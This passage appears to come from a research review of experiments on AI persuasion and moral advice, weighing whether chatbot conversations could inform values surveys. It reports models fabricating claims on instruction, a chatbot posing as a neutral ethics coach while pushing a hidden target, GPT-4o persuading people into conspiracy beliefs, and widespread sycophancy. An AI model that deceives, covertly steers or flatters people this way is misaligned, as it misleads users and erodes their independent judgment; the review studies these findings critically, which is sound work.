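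False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. The inaccuracies seem to be a by-product of filling a conversation with factual claims. A survey designer could therefore introduce them with an instruction that sounds sensible for a briefing, such as "give plenty of facts and evidence."

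Newer models are more persuasive than many human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had models and people argue for the same ten stances on British policy in text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table shows the average movement toward the assigned stance relative to the control group.

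| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, were paid for time spent on research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, most spent eight hours with a tool that showed how the AI had argued and what it would have written in their place, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

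The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

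Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Another experiment in the same study measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But because the bonus was so small, some people may have donated to be agreeable.

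### How much of the change remains

The follow-up results differ widely.

| Study | Topic | Model | Time after the conversation | Share of the immediate change left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory the participant believed | GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | No measurable loss |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
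| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Ten British policy stances | Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 5–10 months (median 10) | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations to a charity | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The 14% is the share of the AI's effect that remained among 2,782 people who rated their attitudes again in September 2026. The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so the remaining share could be anywhere from 3% to about 25%. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donation result comes from a new donation decision, on which any remaining effect was too small to detect.

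The two political results may reflect the same decline measured at different times. If so, the decline must slow down, because an effect that shrank by 60% every month would have practically disappeared after ten months, yet some of it remained. Perhaps much of the immediate change is temporary and a smaller part lasts. This is only a suggestion, because the two studies used different models and issues.

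Timing cannot explain the conspiracy result, since the change in conspiracy beliefs lasted two months, while political attitudes lost more than half their movement in one. An obvious difference is the subject matter. A believer who learns that a photograph she relied on was taken in another year has lost that piece of evidence for good. Support for a policy rests on many considerations, and a person will hear arguments from both sides in the following weeks. Later information may also reinforce the debunking, because most reliable sources agree that the conspiracy theory is false, whereas an assigned policy position has no such agreement behind it.

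But the effects of factual corrections can also fade quickly. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* withdraws the claim that the effects of fact-checks tested during the 2020 American election could still be detected after more than two weeks. WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment in which 4,293 American voters read either a short AI-written article warning them about a false election rumour or a neutral text. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour. The warning lowered belief in the rumour by 0.55 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect was smaller a week later.

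Only the conspiracy study combined factual questions with a rebuttal of each person's own evidence, and this combination is the most plausible reason its effect lasted unusually long. The fact-checks and warnings were not conversations about the reader's own evidence, and the political conversations were mostly about matters that facts alone cannot settle. Repeated measurement could also explain part of the lasting effect, because participants rated the same statement four times and some may have remembered giving up the theory and wanted to be consistent. Separating these explanations would require varying the topic while keeping the procedure and the interval the same, which none of these studies did.

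Whether euthanasia is justifiable looks more like a policy question than like a question about when a photograph was taken, so the political results are the safer guide for items in a values survey.

### From a lasting change to reflection

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattentive answering or a wish to please the researchers. They are right about the part of the change that lasted, but their argument does not cover the 86% that faded. Some of that may have been politeness, but people may also have forgotten what they heard or come across good arguments for the other side.

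They also draw on an older finding in psychology that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner. The AI sent long messages quickly, which left little time for thought. This suggests that its effects should have faded faster than those of the human persuaders, but 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. The human figure is so uncertain, however, that it could be zero or well above the AI's. The comparison gives no sign that AI persuasion is shallower than human persuasion, but it doesn't show that either kind is thoughtful.

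The fact that a belief lasts cannot by itself show that it came from reflection. The best counterexample is in the conspiracy experiment, whose participants started with beliefs that researchers have long considered unusually hard to change. If lasting made a belief reflective, those conspiracy theories would have counted as reflective judgments more than the answers that replaced them.

A chatbot can persuade people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans in which GPT-4o argued either for or against a theory about which the participant was uncertain. A belief created this way may last even though it is false, so a lasting change is not necessarily the result of reflection. Someone may also reflect carefully, change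 her answer, and later forget her reasons or find better ones, so a change that fades was not necessarily mere persuasion.

In *Just the facts*, participants changed their views when the model gave them evidence, but did not measurably do so when it only urged them to. Those who felt persuaded mostly cited the evidence as the reason. We would expect this if people were weighing reasons they could endorse.

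The findings on accuracy make that endorsement less certain. Suppose a respondent changes her view of a policy after a conversation containing 37 claims, then learns that about ten of them were false. She might keep her new view because the true claims were enough. She might also feel that the model had misled her. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Either would be compatible with reflection if the claims were true. But people may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it, which would not be compatible with reflection. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

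The new answer probably depends less on which model led the conversation when the topic is a conspiracy theory than when it is a policy. Any competent and honest model asked about a well-studied conspiracy theory would probably present much the same evidence against it, even without instructions to do so. The instruction to debunk may therefore have affected how forcefully the model argued more than which side it took, so the new answers can reasonably be called reflective. On a policy, a different instruction would have produced a case for the other side, so the change in answers in the political experiments counts as persuasion even if every claim was true.

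If a survey recorded answers right after such a conversation, most of the change it captured would not last. On the euthanasia item, the effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 points at follow-up. If the item behaved like the British policy questions, the same people's aided and unaided answers would be almost indistinguishable within a year. A researcher who wanted to use the aided answers as a standard would then have to explain why answers from the day of the conversation deserve more weight than later ones.

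## Experiments on moral judgments

A researcher can check a chatbot's claim about when a photograph was taken, but has no answer that all sides accept on whether euthanasia is justifiable. If a conversation moves a respondent from 3 to 6 on that item, nobody can tell from the new number alone whether her judgment improved.

Researchers have tried other ways to judge moral advice. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) treat consistency as an uncontroversial requirement, meaning that an adviser should give the same advice on the same issue. This rules out a model that defends a killing in one conversation and condemns it in the next, but a model can pass whether it always defends euthanasia or always condemns it. Factual accuracy is also a useful test. If the respondent answered 3 because she misunderstood what a law permits,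 correcting her is an improvement whatever she concludes afterwards. But accuracy can't settle whether euthanasia is right, because two people can agree on every fact about it and still disagree.

The remaining standard is how a person reached the answer. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish weighing an adviser's reasons from deferring to the adviser. It makes sense to believe a physicist about the states of matter without checking. But many philosophers think it is odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a professor said so, even if the professor is right, since the believer doesn't learn why it is wrong. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a similar view among critics of AI moral advisers, who want these systems to help people think through dilemmas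 themselves instead of giving them verdicts. This standard suits a survey because whether a judgment is reflective depends on what the person considered, not which side they chose. However, how someone reached a judgment is much harder to measure than a change in a rating.

### A chatbot that argues against the first rating

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Each participant considered eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. The researchers chose scenarios that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, which left room for ratings to move in either direction.

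Participants had 13 seconds to rate how immoral the act was and 8 seconds to rate how much punishment it deserved, both on a scale of 1 to 9. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the immorality rating. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Participants rated the act again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated it again 14 to 16 days later.

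The persuading chatbot received the participant's first rating and was instructed to lower it if it was above 5, raise it if it was below 5, and pick a direction at random if it was exactly 5. The instructions described the chatbot as a neutral ethics coach and prohibited it from revealing the direction. It was to ask for the person's reasons, then raise considerations on the chosen side, such as irreversible harm for a stricter judgment or pressure the wrongdoer was under for a more lenient one. Much of this would suit a Socratic dialogue, but the conversation was directed because the chatbot had a hidden target.

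Only 26 of the 47 participants had given a scenario a first rating low enough for the chatbot to try to persuade them to raise it. The table shows the mean ratings of these 26 participants.

| Rating and condition | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immorality, pushed stricter | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Immorality, pushed more lenient | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Immorality, control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
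| Punishment, pushed stricter | 3.23 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| Punishment, pushed more lenient | 6.52 | 6.35 | 6.23 |
| Punishment, control | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4.40 |

Immorality ratings immediately rose by the equivalent of about 16 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot pushed for stricter judgments, and fell by about 5 points when it pushed for more lenient ones. Among all 47 people, ratings that the chatbot pushed down fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and were 6.81 two weeks later.

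Punishment ratings changed less reliably. The table shows only one statistically significant change in them, a rise from 3.23 to 4.25, which appeared at the follow-up but not right after the conversation. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and that people may decide on punishment by a separate process. The result could also mean that the conversation changed people's immorality ratings more than their views, since someone who comes to think an act is less wrong would normally want a milder punishment. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect on punishment.

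Teng and colleagues also claim that the effect on immorality grew over the two weeks, based on effect sizes, which for the lenient direction rose from 0.74 to 1.04. But the ratings right after the conversation and at the follow-up did not differ significantly in either direction, so the data show no measurable loss and do not establish growth. The effect sizes also look high. The article reports immediate effects of 1.58 for the stricter direction and 0.74 for the lenient one, but dividing the changes by the pooled standard deviation of the two ratings gives about 0.95 and 0.45.

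### Regression to the mean

The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings also tend to move toward the middle without any persuasion. The flat control average cannot rule this out, because it combines high and low ratings, whose changes can cancel out. Suppose a participant rates two control scenarios 8 and 3, then 7 and 4 two weeks later. The average is 5.5 both times, although each rating moved one point toward the middle. With the persuading chatbot, both changes would have counted as successes.

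In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues therefore split the control scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Ratings did not change measurably in either group over the five minutes of conversation, while ratings of the persuasion scenarios did. The difference was significant in both directions, so regression to the mean does not explain the immediate effect.

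The two-week result is less secure. Between the second rating and the follow-up, high ratings of control scenarios fell significantly, although no chatbot had argued against them. High ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But because the control ratings fell, the difference made by the chatbot shrank. The supplement gives no means for the split control scenarios, so readers can't calculate from it how much of the difference remained. For low ratings, the comparison rests on about 19 people and was inconclusive.

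Longer reflection is another possible explanation, even for the immediate effect. Participants gave their first rating in seconds, then had five minutes of discussion only for the scenarios on which the chatbot tried to persuade them. A fair discussion might remind people who judged harshly of mitigating circumstances and people who judged mildly of the harm done, which would also pull ratings toward the middle. To separate the chatbot's push from the effect of thinking longer, the researchers would have had to choose at random which way it argued. They did so only for first ratings of exactly 5, and they do not report those results separately.

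### Moral advice assigned at random

Older experiments avoid this problem. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel and colleagues asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got contradictory answers. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of the answers and asked them to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, switching a runaway trolley to another track kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

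Each participant read a randomly assigned answer. Those who read advice in favour of the sacrifice found it more acceptable, and in the bridge case the advice changed the majority verdict. It made little difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. The analysis covers only the 767 people who could later identify both the source and the direction of the advice. The researchers preregistered this rule, but the advice probably had more influence on people who remembered it, so the effect on the whole sample may have been smaller. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) extended the work in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, though it had less effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

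In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used live conversations with GPT-4o instead of a fixed text. They gave one version of the model deontological principles, which base judgments on moral rules, and another utilitarian principles, which base them on consequences for overall welfare. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with the version they had been randomly assigned, then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

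In half the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a benefit that outweighs the harm, so utilitarianism and deontology conflict. In the other half, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, and both theories reject the act. Process dissociation scores a person by the share of harmful acts they reject in each half. The utilitarian score *U* is the share rejected when the benefit is small minus the share rejected when it is large. The deontological score is the share rejected when the benefit is large, divided by 1 − *U*. Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts with small benefits and five out of ten with large benefits has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

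Each version of the model raised the score that matched its principles and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological scores and 0.98 in utilitarian scores. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, or 59% and 74% of their original size. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight and infer that people had internalised the arguments. That is generous, since the deontological difference shrank by about two fifths, and participants saw the same dilemmas each time and may have remembered their answers. But neither regression to the mean nor extra time to think can explain why the two groups moved apart. Their judgments depended on which principles the researchers had given the model, so this was persuasion, however good the arguments were.

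The second experiment had 274 American participants, including a control group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rated 11 proposed policies that the conversations had not covered. The deontological model raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores tended to be less supportive of ten of the policies, including legal euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the model made people more reluctant to support new policies. This conclusion depends on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here the deontological score. The scores were not randomly assigned, so this evidence is weaker than a direct comparison of the groups' policy ratings. The utilitarian model had no such indirect effect on any policy.

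### Whether people notice

Teng and colleagues conclude that their participants were unaware of being influenced, because the participants rated the persuading and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. Those ratings cannot show a lack of awareness. A participant may notice that a chatbot is pushing her and still like it, or find it convincing because its push seemed reasonable. "Convincing" means something different after a neutral chat about cats. Also, with 53 people, a non-significant difference does not show that the ratings were equal. The obvious check is to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

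In their 2023 experiment, Krügel and colleagues asked participants what they would have judged without the chatbot's advice. 80% said their judgment would have been the same. Many of them may have been right, since advice often matches what a person already thinks. Comparing the groups gives better evidence of whether people could discount the advice. If they could do so accurately, the judgments they imagined making without it should not have depended on which advice they read, but they did, nearly as much as the actual judgments. Some participants may have been unwilling to admit that a chatbot had swayed them, but their answers would be just as unreliable in that case. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

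### Recommendations without reasons

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave some participants ChatGPT's recommendation with an argument and others only the recommendation. The argument did not make people more likely to follow the advice, and the same was true when the advice was attributed to a human moral adviser. If people weigh a model's reasons, advice with good reasons should change more minds than a bare recommendation. The researchers suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

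Landes and colleagues found a similar result with everyday choices and GPT-4o. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds a buyer who would pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

In their second study, 490 people first asked an AI adviser for help with other problems. The researchers had instructed the adviser to give half of them useless answers, such as telling one person with idle teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. Everyone then read sensible advice about the dilemma, attributed to the same adviser. People trusted the useless adviser much less, but its advice changed their answers just as much. Among people with the good adviser, the estimated shift in the fitted model was 6 points toward generosity after generous advice and 18 points toward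 selfishness after selfish advice. This is an average of 12 points toward the side the advice recommended.

This could still mean that people judged the reasons on their merits and ignored the source. The third study, with 663 people, tested this by varying the reasons. All participants received the selfish recommendation, but one group got good reasons, another got a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third got absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and feel undervalued. The recommendation with no reasons moved answers 7 points in the direction it advised, while absurd reasons moved them 7 points the other way. The effect of good reasons did not differ significantly from that of no reasons.

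Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. The reaction to absurd reasons supports the claim that people check, since they evidently read what the adviser wrote. The claim that they then defer is less certain. If the groups were about equal in size, the published averages imply that advice with good reasons moved answers by roughly 10 points, and advice without reasons moved them by 7. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a gap of about 9 points in final answers, so good reasons may well have an added effect that the study was too small to confirm. Being told to take the money, even without reasons, may also make people think again about the choice, since most can see for themselves why $300 is better than $200.

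Still, a recommendation with no argument produced most of the effect, whereas in the conspiracy experiments, persuasion without counterevidence had no measurable effect. The two sets of experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but a plausible explanation is that people can learn new facts but usually already know the main considerations in a familiar moral dilemma.

People seem to care about an adviser's reasons when they choose one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and offered them three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The most popular choice, at 40%, was an adviser that argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. The study measured which adviser people wanted to consult, not whether their judgments changed. People may want such an adviser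 because it challenges them, but an adviser that argues from their own values may also win their trust more easily.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked with an AI or a human adviser about dividing a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Neither kind of advice changed how they divided it. This does not contradict the experiments in which the model took a side, because an adviser that goes along with what people already want would produce the same result.

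### A moral survey after a chatbot

If a survey opened with a chatbot conversation, a single recommendation from the model could change respondents' answers, even if it gave no argument for it. Researchers would need to forbid the model to give verdicts and then check the conversations for any it gave anyway. A transcript full of good reasons would not show that they had changed anyone's mind. Asking respondents whether the conversation made them think would not help much either. In the laptop study, people who read good reasons reported more rethinking than people who read none, but their answers did not change measurably more.

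Researchers should also examine how far apart the answers are, not just their average. In the Hong Kong experiment, the gap between the ratings that the chatbot pushed down and those it pushed up shrank from 4.3 points to 2.7 right after the conversation, while the midpoint between them moved by less than half a point. A survey that reported only averages would miss most of this narrowing of disagreement and make public opinion look stable.

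The policy results of Lyu and colleagues raise a further difficulty, because the World Values Survey asks about euthanasia, abortion and the death penalty in the same list. A conversation about one of these could affect answers about the others, and those answers would then not be unaided, even though the model never mentioned their topics. Randomising which item the conversation covers would show how far the influence spreads.

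Researchers could also test directly for deference by randomly assigning people to see the full conversation, only the model's conclusion, or neither. They could reverse the conclusion for half the people in each of the first two groups. If the conclusion alone moved answers as far as the conversation did, the conversation would have added little to the answers beyond the model's opinion.

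## Conversations in which the model is given no side

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told the model what to argue or showed people a ready-made recommendation. A survey designer would instead ask the model to present both sides, or let respondents discuss the question with it. If the model leans toward one side, it could still pull respondents that way. It could also strengthen whatever view they started with by being *sycophantic*, which means telling people what they seem to want to hear.

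### The model's lean in surveys and in conversation

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues measured the political lean of 43 models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, revised August 2026). They asked the models questions from a large American election survey and placed the answers on the same scale as those of 60,000 voters. Every model they placed on the scale fell on the Democratic side. On individual issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. On gun control, immigration and taxes, however, most models fell between those two averages.

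Much of this lean seems to come from a late stage of training. For three model families, Aldahoul and colleagues compared the base version, which has only learned to predict text, with the version that developers then trained as a chatbot. The base versions were mostly near the political centre, while the chatbots were close to strong Democrats. A survey designer therefore can't remove the lean just by leaving positions out of the instructions.

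One-word survey answers may exaggerate the political lean that people meet in conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues also took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, put them to five newer models, and had three other models judge the replies. The judges labelled 64% to 80% of each model's replies neutral and most of the rest liberal. They labelled 30% of Mistral Large 3's replies liberal and 6% conservative, compared with 18% and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the judges agreed only moderately. They also came from companies whose models they were judging, and a judge with the same lean as a reply may label it neutral.

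A model can also argue persuasively without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and artificial users, starting from questions people had posted on Reddit. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. When the models were not told to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63% of human comments on the same posts.

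This result is less alarming than it sounds. The most common technique, found in 69% of replies, was an appeal to logic, which any fair briefing would also contain. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades, and their simulated users had no beliefs to change.

Their comparison with models told to be persuasive is more useful for a survey designer. With that instruction, the share of replies that used framing, which presents an issue in a particular light, rose from 34% to about 53%. The share that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. Leaving out the instruction therefore changes the conversation considerably, but framing remains common enough that the conversation can still favor one side.

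### No detectable shift on policy

Aldahoul and colleagues then tested whether a model's lean changes people's answers. They recruited 1,523 Americans, aiming for equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Each participant considered four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, the software randomly assigned them to one of these conditions:

- an undirected text chat with a model that leaned liberal or conservative on that topic
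- a directed chat, in which such a model had instructions to argue for its side
- a chat with a model told to present both sides
- no chat

After a three-minute chat, participants said whether they supported or opposed the proposal. The researchers chose the models separately for each topic. On gun control, the conservative-leaning ones included Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the liberal-leaning ones included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

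Averaged over the directed and undirected chats, answers moved 3.5 percentage points toward the model's measured position. The directed chats account for all of this movement. The undirected chats had an effect of −0.2 points, and the effect of the directed chats was 10.6 points larger. The 3.5-point average therefore depends on how many chats of each kind the researchers ran, and is not an estimate of the effect of an ordinary conversation.

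The null result for undirected chats is fairly precise. Aldahoul and colleagues took the odds of a conservative answer after a chat with a conservative-leaning model and divided them by the odds after a chat with a liberal-leaning one. If the lean makes no difference, this *odds ratio* is 1. They estimated it at 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.17. Before the experiment, they had set the smallest ratio they would consider meaningful at 1.56, which is well above the interval.

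That threshold was not very strict, since even the blended effect of 3.5 points has an odds ratio of only 1.48. But the interval also excludes much smaller effects. It runs from about −2 to +1.5 percentage points when converted at the rate implied by the study's other results.

Comparing liberal-leaning with conservative-leaning models would miss a shift that both produced in the same direction, so Aldahoul and colleagues also compared each group whose model was given no side with people who had no chat or a balanced one. The odds ratios for a conservative answer were 0.97 and 0.99, so there was no sign of a common shift either.

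The balanced chat, in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet presented both sides, is the closest to what a survey designer would want. People's answers afterwards were about the same as without a chat (odds ratio 1.03, 90% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.27), although the interval is wide enough that a modest effect remains possible.

Participants answered only once about each proposal, so the experiment also cannot show whether some moved toward a proposal while others moved away from it. If 10% moved each way, the balanced chat might have helped them think, or it might only have made their answers less stable.

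It is also unclear how much of the models' lean participants saw. The researchers had measured that lean from survey answers. Undirected conversations ended on the side of the model's measured position 50% of the time, as expected by chance, compared with 60% of directed ones. The models may have shown little of their lean in three minutes, especially since most models are relatively moderate on three of the four topics. If so, the result shows that a lean on a questionnaire need not influence people in a short chat, though a lean that comes through clearly still might.

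### A shift in spoken conversations about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found that talking with a model given no side changed people's answers. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). Most then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The undirected version was instructed only to discuss the question, keep its replies short and keep the conversation going. Two directed versions were each also instructed to support one of the two positions and maintain it "if tenable", but not to persuade. The control group instead made a short recording of their own views. Everyone then answered the question again.

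| Condition | People | Average change | Effect relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (recorded own views) | 164 | −0.22 | – |
| Undirected | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 |
| Directed: "not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 |
| Directed: "too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 |

Negative numbers are movement toward "not far enough". The last column adjusts for people's first answers, so it differs slightly from a simple subtraction.

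The control group's answers also moved in the feminist direction. Its members only stated their views aloud and answered a second time, but they moved about two fifths as far as the undirected group. The remaining effect of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.66) is small, equivalent to less than 4 points on a 100-point scale. Some of it could still come from thinking rather than from the model, because the recordings were brief while the conversations lasted ten minutes.

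Splitting the two effects of the directed conversations, as in the earlier euthanasia example, gives 0.67 points of movement toward the model's side and 0.29 points toward feminism whichever side the model took. The undirected effect of −0.37 is close to that shared movement toward feminism, so it could be reflection, if thinking about the subject for ten minutes tends to make people more sympathetic to feminism. But the model did not argue both sides equally well.

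When GPT-4o supported the view that feminism had not gone far enough, it introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations and addressed the reasons of 83% of the participants who disagreed with it. When it supported the view that feminism had gone too far, it introduced evidence in 88% of conversations but addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of those who disagreed, and it hedged and changed the subject more often. Frantzi and colleagues infer that the model has a built-in lean toward feminism, which affects both its output when it is given no side and how well it defends an assigned one. They also acknowledge that good arguments for the "too far" side may be scarcer, and that people may want to appear supportive of feminism.

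The undirected model had more effect on people who started on the "too far" side. In the main analysis, someone who first answered 8 moved about 0.7 points toward feminism relative to the control group, while someone who first answered 2 hardly moved. This pattern is consistent with the model leaning toward feminism, but it was no longer statistically significant in an alternative analysis that accounted for the ends of the scale.

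The study also lost about 29% of the people who passed its first attention check. Most of those who dropped out had never spoken with the model, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between conditions, so dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

### Explaining the difference

The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Aldahoul and colleagues | Frantzi and colleagues |
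|---|---|---|
| Topic | Specific proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes | Whether feminism has gone too far |
| Medium | Text | Voice |
| Length | 3 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Models | Several, chosen for opposite leans | GPT-4o |
| Control | No conversation | Short recording of own views |
| Answer | Support or oppose, once | 0 to 10, before and after |

The two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to. The undirected effect on feminism is about 0.14 standard deviations, which a standard conversion turns into an odds ratio of about 1.28 on a support-or-oppose question. The policy experiment's intervals extend to about 1.2, so they narrowly exclude a liberal shift that large. A true effect of 0.2 points on the feminism scale would be compatible with both studies. Undirected conversations may therefore have a small effect that one experiment overestimated by chance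 and the other could not detect.

If the difference is real, the topic is the most plausible explanation. Many Americans have heard arguments about gun control for years and know where their party stands. Whether feminism has gone too far is a vaguer question, and Frantzi and colleagues deliberately left it open to interpretation. Someone might think of arguments on social media before the conversation and of unequal pay after it. Her answer could then change because she understood the question differently. The choice of model is a less plausible explanation, because GPT-4o was also one of the liberal-leaning models in the policy experiment.

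The length of the conversation may matter too. Three minutes were enough for a directed model to change answers, but a model with only a weak lean may need longer. Participants typed nothing in 391 of the policy chats, but excluding these chats left the odds ratio for the undirected model at 1.02.

The conversations also started differently. The policy experiment's instructions suggested that participants ask the chatbot to explain the proposal, list pros and cons, or debate it, while the model in the feminism experiment opened by asking for the participant's opinion. A model has less opportunity to show a lean when listing pros and cons than in an open exchange of views. Neither experiment compared voice with text, so the effect of the medium is unknown.

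The difference in controls cannot explain why an effect appeared only in the feminism experiment. The policy experiment compared undirected chats with no chat, so its estimate would have included any effect of thinking about the issue for three minutes, yet the estimate was still close to zero.

Researchers could settle the matter with one experiment that covers both topics and measures answers on the same scale before and after the conversation. They would randomly vary the conversation's length and medium, and give the control group the same amount of time to speak or write about the question on their own. They would also need at least two models that are given no side but whose conversations lean in different directions, as judged by independent readers.

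If answers diverged depending on which model people talked to, the cause would be the model's lean. If answers shifted the same way with both models and in the control group, reflection would be the better explanation. If they shifted with both models but not in the control group, the cause would be unclear, because the models might share a lean or might both be good at making people think.

Such an experiment would need about 600 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 points with 80% power, if individual changes varied as much as they did in the feminism study. That is feasible, since Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 participants for their experiment with six models.

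### When the model confirms the first answer

Sycophancy could have an effect that neither average would show. If the model praises a respondent's reasoning after her first answer, she may repeat that answer with more confidence. In the data, it would look like a judgment she had examined and kept, even though nobody had examined it.

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that sycophancy cannot explain their results, because they fixed each model's side in advance and participants had not told the model their position beforehand. This is convincing for the directed chats, in which the model argued for its side whatever the participant thought. But in an undirected chat, a participant could reveal her view in her first message, and the model could agree with it. The experiment could not detect this because it had no record of her view from before the chat.

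Frantzi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the transcripts and label a conversation sycophantic if it met at least two criteria, such as excessive praise or challenges that the model hedged or dropped when the participant resisted. Gemini applied the label to 98.2% of undirected conversations and about 87% of directed ones. It agreed with a human coder on 18 of the 19 transcripts checked.

Sycophantic conversations did not change opinions measurably more or less than other conversations. The estimated difference was −0.05 points, and it did not depend significantly on the participant's first answer. But participants rated the model's arguments in sycophantic conversations 2.7 points closer to their own beliefs on a ten-point scale, and the conversations 1.7 points more persuasive.

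The data are too limited to establish Frantzi and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy affects how people feel about a conversation rather than what they believe afterwards. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not labelled sycophantic, and only about three of those were undirected. The estimate is so uncertain that sycophancy could have moved answers by half a point in either direction, which is more than the undirected model's total effect. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random, so the participants whom the model flattered may already have differed from the others.

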